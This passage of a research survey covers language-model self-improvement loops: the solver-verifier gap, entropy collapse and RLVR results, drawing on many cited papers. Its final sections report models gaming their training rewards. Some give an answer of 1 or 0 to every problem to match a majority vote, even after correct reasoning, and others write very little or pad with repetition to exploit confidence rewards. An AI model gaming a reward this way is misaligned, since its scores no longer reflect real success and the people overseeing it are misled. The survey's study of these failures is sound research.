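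With the 7-billion-weight model, Song and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice judge, which gives no reasons. Its score is the probability the model assigns to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". With this judge, the gap closed in a single round. It immediately pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%, while the judge that gives reasons slightly improved accuracy on most questions. In the limiting case of a completely consistent filter, applying the filter again would change nothing once training had eliminated every answer it rejects.

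Part of the first-round improvement came from learning the answer format, not from judging. The accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-weight models rose by more than the gap, which should not happen if training only reproduces the reweighted answers. The benchmark required a particular format for the final answer, and before training the models sometimes gave the right number in the wrong format. Their scores were therefore higher under a lenient scorer that accepted other formats than under the strict one, but after one round the two scores matched. Comparing only the strict scores before and after training would overstate how much the models improved at mathematics.

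As in the worked example, pass@k rose over the rounds for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. To find out why, the researchers replaced the 7-billion-weight model's judge. When they used the known answers instead, pass@k at large $k$ no longer fell. It still fell when the 72-billion-weight model was the judge, because that model also accepted some wrong answers and training concentrated on them. Even a perfect judge doesn't always prevent a loss of variety. Other loops with known answers have lost variety as accuracy rose, which is called self-improvement reversal.

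### Which models and tasks have a gap

Song and colleagues also measured the gap before training across many models, sampling 128 answers per question. The table gives their results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, using a judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 and keeps those scoring at least 8.

| Weights (billions) | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
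| 1.8 | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap grows with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Song and colleagues describe the growth as steady and conjecture that it is linear in the logarithm of computation. The trend is clear despite a dip at 7 billion weights, but it disappeared in the assistant versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. The absolute gap shows no similar trend, because larger models have fewer errors left to remove.

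When the researchers varied the sizes of the judge and the answering model separately, a larger judge widened the gap, while a larger answering model narrowed it because its mistakes are harder to detect. Combining judges also widened the gap. For Qwen-1.5 with 7 billion weights, the gap was 7.5 points with the multiple-choice judge alone and 4.0 with the judge that gave reasoned verdicts, but 9.0 when only answers that both accepted were kept. The researchers didn't test whether combining judges makes a loop last longer.

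There was almost no gap on trivia. Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights answered 41.5% of Natural Questions correctly, and filtering its answers changed this by less than 0.3 percentage points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking an answer draws on the same memory as producing it. But they used only the multiple-choice judge for this test, and newer models can recognize some facts they can't reliably recall.

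Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 about the scores of basketball games. For games from around 2013, the model produced the right score 50% of the time, but accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. This gap appeared for facts with moderate coverage on the web. The model could neither recall nor recognize facts with very little coverage, and it could do both for facts with a great deal. These results don't establish that a self-training loop would work on moderately covered facts, because the judge would have to detect the model's own mistakes, which may be more convincing than altered scores.

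Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than solving a large puzzle, so Sudoku should suit self-improvement better. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. Only three of the base models had a gap of more than one point, and all three had at least 70 billion weights. Reweighting roughly tripled the accuracy of Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights, from 8.8% to 25.8%. Most of the others gained nothing, including some equally large ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked Sudoku grids, so the smaller models couldn't even check a grid.

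### Improvement as sharpening

A loop without outside information can't add knowledge to a model. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose that the loop makes existing knowledge easier to reach through sharpening, which moves probability towards the answers that the model itself scores highest. Their theory scores an answer by the logarithm of its probability under the model, the same score that Fu and colleagues later analysed over many rounds.

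A model can miss its most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. A leads to two equally likely endings, and B leads to only one. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces an answer that starts with A and has a probability of 30%, while the answer that starts with B has a probability of 40%. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is computationally intractable in the worst case.

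In the simplest form of sharpening, the model writes $N$ answers to each of $n$ questions and trains on the most probable one for each. Let $C$ be the average over questions of one divided by the probability of the top answer, the quantity that appeared as $\kappa_0$ in Fu's theorem. Huang and colleagues consider the share of questions on which the trained model still gives the original model's top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. With probability at least $1-\rho$, and leaving out constants, this share is at most

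$$\frac{\log(M/\rho)}{\delta n} + \frac{C\,\log(2/\delta)}{N}$$

where $M$ is the number of different models that training could produce. The first term shrinks with more questions and the second with more samples per question. If the top answers are improbable, $C$ is large and the model needs many samples to find them.

The theory predicts that improvement depends on what the model can already produce and stops once the model assigns nearly all its probability to its top answer. As in Fu's analysis, accuracy rises only if probable answers tend to be correct.

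In practice, more probable answers are often better. Huang and colleagues tested several models on mathematics, logic and science questions. Choosing the most probable of 50 answers beat ordinary sampling in every combination of model and task. The results were mixed against the stronger baseline of taking the most likely token at each step. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples, and in some cases more samples lowered accuracy. One reason was that short answers tend to be more probable, so the selection favoured answers that skipped the reasoning.

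The researchers also trained models on the selected answers in four cases that had looked promising. Accuracy relative to the token-by-token baseline rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH and 12% on logic questions, but by only 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of about 6 points. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they probably overstate the gains. They support the idea that a model can learn through training to produce the better answers that extra sampling finds, but they cover only one round.

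### A model of the whole curve

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025), Sun, Liang and colleagues tried to predict the course of an entire training run. They measure uncertainty as the average negative log-probability the model gives its answers. $U_s$ is the uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers, and $U_v$ is the uncertainty of answers it selects from several candidates. The solver-verifier gap is $G = U_s - U_v$.

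The central assumption is that this gap drives both quantities down, and that ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -p\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -q\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad p > q \ge 0$$

where $t$ counts epochs (passes of generating, selecting and training), and $G_\infty$ is the gap that remains at the end. Subtracting one equation from the other and solving gives

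$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-(p-q)t}$$

$$U_s(\infty) = U_s(0) - \frac{p}{p-q}\,(G_0 - G_\infty)$$

Each epoch closes the same fraction of the remaining distance, so the gains get smaller. From a given starting point, a larger initial gap leads to a better final result. Sun and colleagues fitted a decay rate $p-q$ of 0.244 for one base model with a billion weights, so the distance halves about every 2.8 epochs.

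For Phi-4-mini, accuracy on the training questions rose from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K and from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH. The curves account for more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten epochs on both datasets. But the researchers chose the form of the equations to match the behaviour they observed, and many smooth curves that level off would fit ten points about as well. The fit describes saturation but doesn't explain why the judge stops providing useful information.

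Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. The two were closely correlated in most of Sun's experiments, but almost uncorrelated for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH. By this measure, a model that grows more confident in wrong answers would appear to improve.

Two later runs don't follow the predicted curve. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 21.4% to 25.9%, 42.6% and 66.4% after 10, 20 and 30 training steps, and was 65.2% at step 50. The gains therefore grew until step 30 and had stopped by step 50. Average answer length rose from 3,548 to 20,050 tokens over the run. The model was tested with its built-in long-reasoning mode switched off, so it may partly have been learning to use an ability it already had.

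The other run, in *Better, Faster* (2026), trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on medical questions for five rounds. Under both STaR and a version of ReST, accuracy rose and then fell, possibly because the model overfitted to easy examples. With a method that collected more of the difficult examples, accuracy kept rising, though by less each round. Sun's equations allow for shrinking gains but not for a decline.

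### Newer models

Stronger models don't always gain more from judging themselves, even though the relative gap grows with model size. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They used a measure closely related to the gap, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. When models judged their own work, the gains were minimal for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length, but larger for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

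Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the two older families. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the families differ in many other ways. Judges from a different family gave larger gains, and the gains were smaller when the judge's own answers more closely resembled those it was judging. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

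A gap between different models can also narrow. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which several models learn from one another's answers. It reports that training narrowed the gap between each model and its best available judge on every dataset.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, ran the most direct test of what limits a self-training loop once its gains stop. The model had to solve puzzles by working out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. Gemma 3 judged each of its own answers several times, and the researchers then used DPO to train it on pairs of answers whose verdicts were consistent enough. The smallest version, with 1 billion weights, improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% in one round.

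The 4-billion-weight version's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after the first round and 43.3% after the second. In the third round, it reached 44.1% when the researchers lowered the agreement they required between verdicts, but fell to 42.5% under the original rule. These differences are about the size of the variation between repeated tests, so the loop had effectively stopped improving the model after two rounds. The 12-billion-weight version, using a procedure in which it revised its answers after feedback from its own judge, reached 52.8%. This was close to the 53.6% it achieved with true labels, but the procedure required a lot of computation.

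Qi and colleagues then took the 4-billion-weight model after its second round and used the correct solutions to label its answers for the third round. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. The model was still producing correct answers it could learn from, but its own judgments were no longer good enough to identify them.

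## Training only on answers known to be correct

Even when a program compares every final answer with the known one, accuracy levels off, answers become more alike, and in some runs accuracy collapses. Mistakes in judging, which stalled or damaged the self-judged loops, can't explain these problems, because the program rejects wrong answers, however convincing.

### Self-improvement reversal

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) tested such loops on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models answered five-option questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), math problems (GSM8K and MATH) and short programming exercises (MBPP). The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the dataset's own solutions. In each later round, the model wrote 50 answers to every training question, and they trained it in one of three ways: fine-tuning on the correct answers, DPO on pairs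 of a correct and an incorrect answer, or the two in turn.

The table gives pass@1 after the initial fine-tuning and the best score that any of the three methods reached later.

| | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4% → 74.1% | 73.4% → 79.9% | 75.4% → 80.5% |
| GSM8K | 41.6% → 53.9% | 61.8% → 72.8% | 66.4% → 73.3% |
| MATH | 5.9% → 8.1% | 11.6% → 17.6% | 15.3% → 18.7% |
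| MBPP | 19.0% → 23.6% | 35.2% → 37.0% | 44.2% → 46.4% |

Accuracy generally rose at first, then flattened or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. Picking the best round and method by test score makes all of these results look better than they are, and some of the gains are small. On MBPP, for example, LLaMA3-8B solved 11 more of the 500 problems. The gain for Mistral-7B on MATH is uncertain because a chart in the 2025 conference version shows 3.7 points, not 6.0.

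The researchers then took the questions that Mistral-7B got right in a later round but had missed after the initial fine-tuning, and gave the earlier model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. The loop had mostly raised the probability of correct answers that the model could already produce. The result is weak evidence of this on CommonsenseQA, since random guessing among five options would almost certainly succeed within 64 attempts, but stronger evidence on MBPP, where a program has to pass tests.

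Meanwhile, the answers became more alike. Wu, Li and Liu measured the share of distinct word sequences across 50 answers to a question, the average difference in meaning between the answers, and, on GSM8K, the share of distinct equations. All three measures fell under all three training methods. They measured correct and incorrect answers separately; otherwise, a model would look less varied just because it made fewer mistakes. Answers can become less varied and still be correct, however, and the researchers didn't report pass@k for the later models, which would have shown whether the lost variety had cost any solutions.

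Results on other problems also changed. After training on GSM8K, Mistral-7B took the algebra part of MATH, which has five levels of difficulty. Its accuracy fell with fine-tuning and with the alternating method, but rose with DPO. All three methods widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels,

$$\frac{A_1 - A_5}{A_1}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_5$ are the accuracies on levels 1 and 5. Wu, Li and Liu conclude that DPO improved results on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. The measure can't establish this by itself. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% on level 1 and from 15% to 16% on level 5, the gap widens from 0.75 to 0.77 although the model has improved on both.

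Self-improvement reversal is the combination of rising accuracy and declines on other measures. The makeup of the training data may explain part of it. With 50 samples per question, a question that the model gets right 80% of the time contributes about 40 correct answers to fine-tuning, while one that it gets right 2% of the time contributes one on average. Unless researchers correct for this imbalance, each round mostly trains the model on what it already does well.

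The pattern only partly held in a larger model. Llama-2 with 70 billion weights, trained on GSM8K with the alternating method, also lost variety, and its accuracy started falling after the fourth round. But its accuracy on MATH rose, while Mistral-7B's had fallen. Wu, Li and Liu suggest that larger models transfer what they learn better. They also trained this model differently, adjusting a small set of added weights instead of all the original ones, which could have limited the damage.

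A follow-up, *Reversal Is Structural*, argues that the losses are not a statistical quirk. It maps problems onto a network of mathematical concepts and their prerequisites, and proposes training with this map to recover rare, advanced skills.

### Rise and collapse

A model can also lose accuracy on the task it is training on, as in the coding experiment mentioned earlier. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, used REINFORCE and a pass-or-fail grader to train two Qwen-2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, on competitive-programming problems. In one run of 200 weight updates, with the same grader and kind of problem throughout, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 updates and then fell to near zero by the end.

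A KL penalty didn't help. Lin compared three settings over three consecutive stretches of 50 steps, each starting from the model that the previous one had produced. Pass@1 reached at least 94% at some point in every stretch, but usually ended far lower:

| KL penalty | End of stretch 1 | End of stretch 2 | End of stretch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 75% | 22% |
| Fixed | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| Increasing | 0% | 6% | 0% |

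Lin's explanation is that the penalty tied the model to a reference model that training had already damaged. That can't explain the first stretch of training, which started from an undamaged model.

The result depended heavily on the starting checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Twenty more steps from the step-50 checkpoint raised pass@1 from 63% to 81%, while twenty more from step 150 lowered it from 41% to 0%. Lin describes the step-150 checkpoint as collapsed, although 41% is well above the untrained model's 25%. Individual scores in this experiment evidently fluctuate a lot.

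The main experiment chained ten 20-step runs, which Lin calls campaigns. Normally, each campaign continued from the end of the previous one. With early stopping, each continued from the previous campaign's best checkpoint and ran for three more steps than that campaign had taken to reach its peak, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20. The table shows the 7-billion-weight model's results after ten campaigns.

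| Training method | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Number of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

All four averages are below the 25.0% that the model scored before any training, so the remedies appear to have limited the damage without producing a lasting gain. The ranking is also uncertain because each average covers three to five chains. One of the three chains that combined GRPO with early stopping scored 33–34% after its eighth and ninth campaigns and then fell to 0% in the tenth, which pulled the average below that of GRPO alone.

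The smaller model finished at 4.9% with REINFORCE, 6.8% with GRPO and 8.2% with early stopping. It did best, at 9.5%, with a controller that reviewed each campaign and decided whether to continue normally, run a shorter trial or reject the result.

Within a campaign, average pass@1 fell by about 17 points under both update rules, from a peak of 34.3% to 16.6% at the end with REINFORCE and from 36.9% to 20.4% with GRPO. Lin concludes that GRPO doesn't prevent the fall but carries more of the improvement into the next campaign.

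Noise could account for much of this gap. Each campaign had 30 held-out problems. If an unchanging model solves a quarter of such problems, its scores on different sets of 30 would have a standard deviation of about 8 points. If each step's score came from a test of that size, the highest of 20 scores would exceed the last by about 15 points on average, even though the model had not gotten worse. Noise would also produce drops within a single step, which Lin reports as typical of the collapse.

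The measured damage also depends on the test. After five campaigns of plain REINFORCE, the larger model averaged 12.3% in one evaluation and 41.5% in another, both on held-out Python problems. The typical size of the collapse remains unclear, but the falls to zero are harder to attribute to noise. Gemma-3-4B similarly rose from 0% to 32.8% and fell back to 0% in a single 20-step run.

Lin attributes the collapse to the model narrowing around brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. The main results don't measure variety, so they can't confirm this, though other researchers have measured such narrowing directly.

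### Entropy collapse

The usual measure is entropy, which expresses how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and researchers average the entropy $H$ over many positions in many answers. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, 0.33 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%. Entropy collapse is a large fall in this average, usually early in training, after which the model tries few alternatives. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of reinforcement learning.

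A correct judge doesn't prevent this, because the judge treats two correct answers alike while the training doesn't. Suppose a question has two correct answers with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $J$ is the total probability of a correct answer. If training can adjust each answer separately and follows the average REINFORCE update in small steps, then, up to the learning rate,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (1-J)\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

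The model samples the more common of two correct answers more often, so training reinforces it more often and its lead grows. If the two answers start at 30% and 10%, they reach 80% and 10% when overall accuracy is 90%, and about 95% and 4% when it is 99%. The ideal update with a KL penalty would have kept their ratio at three to one. This suggests that the training method, as well as the reward, causes the loss of variety.

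*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, meaning tokens in answers that scored above the baseline. Reducing the weight of those tokens in training gives some control over entropy.

Once entropy is low, the model also has less to learn from, because GRPO needs answers with different scores. In a group of 16 answers, all are correct 85% of the time if the model solves the question 99% of the time, and all are wrong equally often if it solves the question 1% of the time. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a related theoretical result that, without entropy control, the remaining entropy limits the size of the updates.

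Falling entropy isn't always a bad sign, since a model has to commit to good answers in order to become more accurate. *No Free Lunch* (2025) credits Cui and colleagues with an empirical formula that relates performance $R$ to entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the formula to training results. As entropy falls, performance rises towards $b-a$, its value at zero entropy. If the formula holds, a run whose entropy nears zero early can improve little after that. But *Revisiting Entropy* finds that the correlation between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task, so entropy is an unreliable predictor on most benchmarks.

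Several remedies slow the collapse. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes giving the model a bonus for keeping its entropy up. A bonus of 0.005 preserved entropy better than one of 0.001 and gave better test results. In the NVIDIA report *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that sampling at a higher temperature, which selects unlikely tokens more often, only delayed the collapse. A small KL penalty worked better, as did loosening the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, which lets rare tokens become likely faster.

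However, more entropy doesn't always improve learning. One of Liu's settings raised entropy without improving results. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite of collapse, entropy explosion, where answers become so random that noise obscures the training signal. It reports that loosening the upper limit prevents collapse, but performance still stalls later.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

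Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on scores a program can check, has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models hundreds of attempts at each problem before and after training.

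Yue and colleagues found that their trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
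| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Most of the narrowing therefore came after most of the gain in pass@1. During those later steps, pass@1 was still rising quickly on the training problems, so a researcher who looked only at those problems would have seen steady progress.

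The original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024 at least once in many attempts. A version trained with RLVR solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. On a sample of coding problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had not. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

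Narrowing did not occur under every algorithm. Of the six that the researchers compared on the 821 test problems, three produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 than the original, the best at 69.7%. But the comparison used GRPO's scores from step 150, before most of their decline, so longer training might have lowered the other algorithms' scores too.

Low entropy explains only part of the difference. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the original's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. They also tried adding a KL penalty, which left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty a tenth as strong helped preserve entropy in their runs, but they started from a different model, which had already learned to write long chains of reasoning.

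Learning from a stronger model had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 outperformed the original at every number of attempts. This training gave it solutions that it might never have sampled itself, whereas a model that trains only on its own answers has no outside source of solutions.

One objection is that pass@k counts an attempt as successful even when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. By this measure, trained models did better than their base models for every number of attempts.

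Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems themselves. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the original model rarely solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six. These samples are small, and guessing may still exaggerate the narrowing in mathematics. But the same crossover appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

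The dispute also depends on what counts as an ability. If a problem counts as solved when any of 256 attempts is correct, a model that solves it once in 370 tries on average has about an even chance of getting credit. A user who asks once would hardly say that the model can solve it, and would see a large improvement if training raised the chance to one in two. But these rare successes matter for a self-improvement loop, because later rounds could learn from those correct answers.

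Another possibility is that the runs were too short. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. When they continued the first run without changes, the model's score on a set of programming problems dropped sharply. They then made the current model the new reference for the KL penalty and cleared the optimizer's state, its running record of past updates. Performance recovered, and they repeated the reset whenever progress stalled or scores fell.

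Over eight runs, the average score rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, since the starting model often put answers in the wrong kind of brackets. On some harder puzzles, the model made little progress. The experiment shows that checked rewards can keep raising accuracy over long training if researchers watch for problems and intervene. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Liu and colleagues didn't compare the two models' pass@k over many attempts.

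*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RLVR often fails to expand what a model can solve, and attributes this to missing rewards. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time. The paper argues that planning the order of the training problems, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond this limit. It proposes testing whether previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts, which is a stricter standard than higher pass@1.

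## Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer

These loops depend on known answers that someone has to supply. A vote among the model's own answers can replace them. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards every answer that matches the most common one. This can work without human labels on mathematics problems because the most common answer is right more often than a single answer. Earlier work mostly used votes for one or a few rounds of fine-tuning. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used them in reinforcement learning, with a new vote at every update.

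### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. Each update used 16 questions, with 32 answers per question. An answer scored 1 if its final result matched the most common result for that question and 0 if it didn't. A variant of REINFORCE compared each score with the average of the other 31. As a baseline, the researchers also trained the model on the true answers.

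They used three sets of training problems and tested the models on recent competition problems. When they trained on MATH or on older AIME problems, rewarding agreement with the majority answer worked about as well as rewarding the true answer. At its best, the majority reward roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each of the three training sets.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 mostly competition-level problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the supervised run's final accuracy, and then collapsed while the supervised run kept improving. Training on MATH also collapsed when it continued beyond two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO.

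As accuracy fell, the reward the model earned from its own votes and its KL divergence from the original model both jumped. A developer could watch for both jumps, because neither measurement requires knowing the correct answers. After 1,200 updates, the model responded to every problem with a few unrelated words or symbols and a final answer of 1.

This differs from the entropy collapse seen with known answers, where the model's choice of tokens narrows. In Shafayat's run, the tokens became almost random, and only the final answer stopped varying. The reward depends only on the final answer, so once every response ended in 1, the text before it made no difference to the reward.

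### What the vote rewards

Let $P_x(a)$ be the probability that the model's final answer to question $x$ is $a$. With enough samples, the most probable answer wins the vote, and the expected reward is

$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \max_a P_x(a)$$

The reward in this formula depends on how often the model's answers agree, not on whether they are correct. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same answer to the same question. A model that solves every problem earns the maximum, but so does a model that answers "1" to every problem, which is far easier to learn when the problems are hard.

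The KL penalty does little to stop a model from always giving the same answer. Suppose the original model answers 1 to some question 2% of the time. The nearest model that always answers 1 keeps those responses and drops all the others, and its divergence from the original is $\log(1/0.02)$, or about 3.9. Shafayat and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001, so the penalty for this change is about 0.004. If the original model's most common answer had a probability of 40%, the change raises the average reward for agreement by 0.6.

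*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies the ideal update under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ to majority-vote rewards. The leading answer scores 1 and all others score 0, so each update multiplies the leading answer's odds (its probability divided by the combined probability of all the others) by $e^{1/\beta}$.

In this example, two questions each have three possible answers, with initial probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The correct answer starts at 40% on one question and 35% on the other. With $\beta = 1$, four ideal updates change the chance of a correct answer as follows.

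| | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer leads | 40.0% | 64.4% | 83.1% | 93.1% | 97.3% |
| Wrong answer leads | 35.0% | 20.7% | 9.8% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Mean accuracy | 37.5% | 42.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% | 49.4% |

The reward rises to 97.3% on both questions. Mean accuracy levels off at 50%, the share of questions on which the original model's most common answer was correct.

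The calculation explains the early gains and predicts a plateau, but it can't explain the collapse. He and colleagues assume that the same answer keeps winning the vote on each question, and 1 can't have been the leading answer to every DAPO problem. The calculation leaves out that the model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that makes 1 more likely on one question can make it more likely on others. Once 1 starts winning votes on those questions, training rewards it there too.

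An experiment with very few questions supports this explanation. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it came to answer nearly every problem consistently, but accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that a model can quickly settle on a separate answer to each of 30 problems. All 32 answers to a problem then agree and receive equal scores, so training has nothing left to change. A large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the model's answers disagree, and giving the same answer to every question is the simplest way to match the majority on all of them.

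### Correct reasoning, wrong box

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed the collapse at an earlier stage. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority answer. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates. At update 846, one response correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then put 0 in the box for the final answer. Another derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and also boxed 0. Both earned the full reward because all the other responses had boxed 0 too.

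In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the same behaviour in a model that correctly added 109 and 33 to get 142 and then gave 0 as its answer. The share of votes matching the true answer rose briefly in their experiment and then fell to nearly zero. The models could evidently still solve such problems at this stage, and someone who read only the reasoning would have seen nothing wrong.

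### Rewards for confidence

A vote requires final answers that a program can compare. Several related methods avoid this by rewarding the model's confidence in the text it writes. Let $P_t$ be the model's probabilities for the token at position $t$, $H_t$ their entropy, and $n$ the length of the response. An entropy reward favours low average entropy, while self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from $U$, which treats every token as equally likely:

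$$\text{entropy reward} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H_t, \qquad \text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, P_t)$$

Zhang and colleagues compared both with majority voting, and training collapsed with all three on MATH and on the English part of DAPO. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy rose and then fell with each of five rewards, including the vote. They also varied four training settings, such as the number of answers per question, and nearly every setting ended in decline. A run that combined the most stable choices still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

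One reward in He's comparison was the probability of the whole response, which favours short responses, as in the sharpening experiments. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003. The model learned to exploit this reward by writing very little. Under the entropy rewards, it learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict and adding it lowers the average entropy. For example, 100 tokens of reasoning with an entropy of 0.3, followed by 900 repetitive tokens at 0.01, average 0.04.

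The voting and self-certainty rewards declined most slowly in He's experiments. Rahman and colleagues, however, saw self-certainty collapse in every setting they tried, even with a model that remained stable under voting. The order in which these rewards fail seems to depend on the model and the data.

### When weak supervision was enough

Rahman and colleagues asked which models can learn from poor supervision. They tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using very few problems, partly wrong labels or the model's own judgments. With 1,024 training problems and a reward for matching the model's majority answer, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved without collapsing, and it did so in mathematics and science. Alibaba had trained this model on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text.

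The researchers replaced true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, so the wrong labels in their experiments resembled the mistakes of a majority vote. In mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong. The Llama models got worse once half were wrong.

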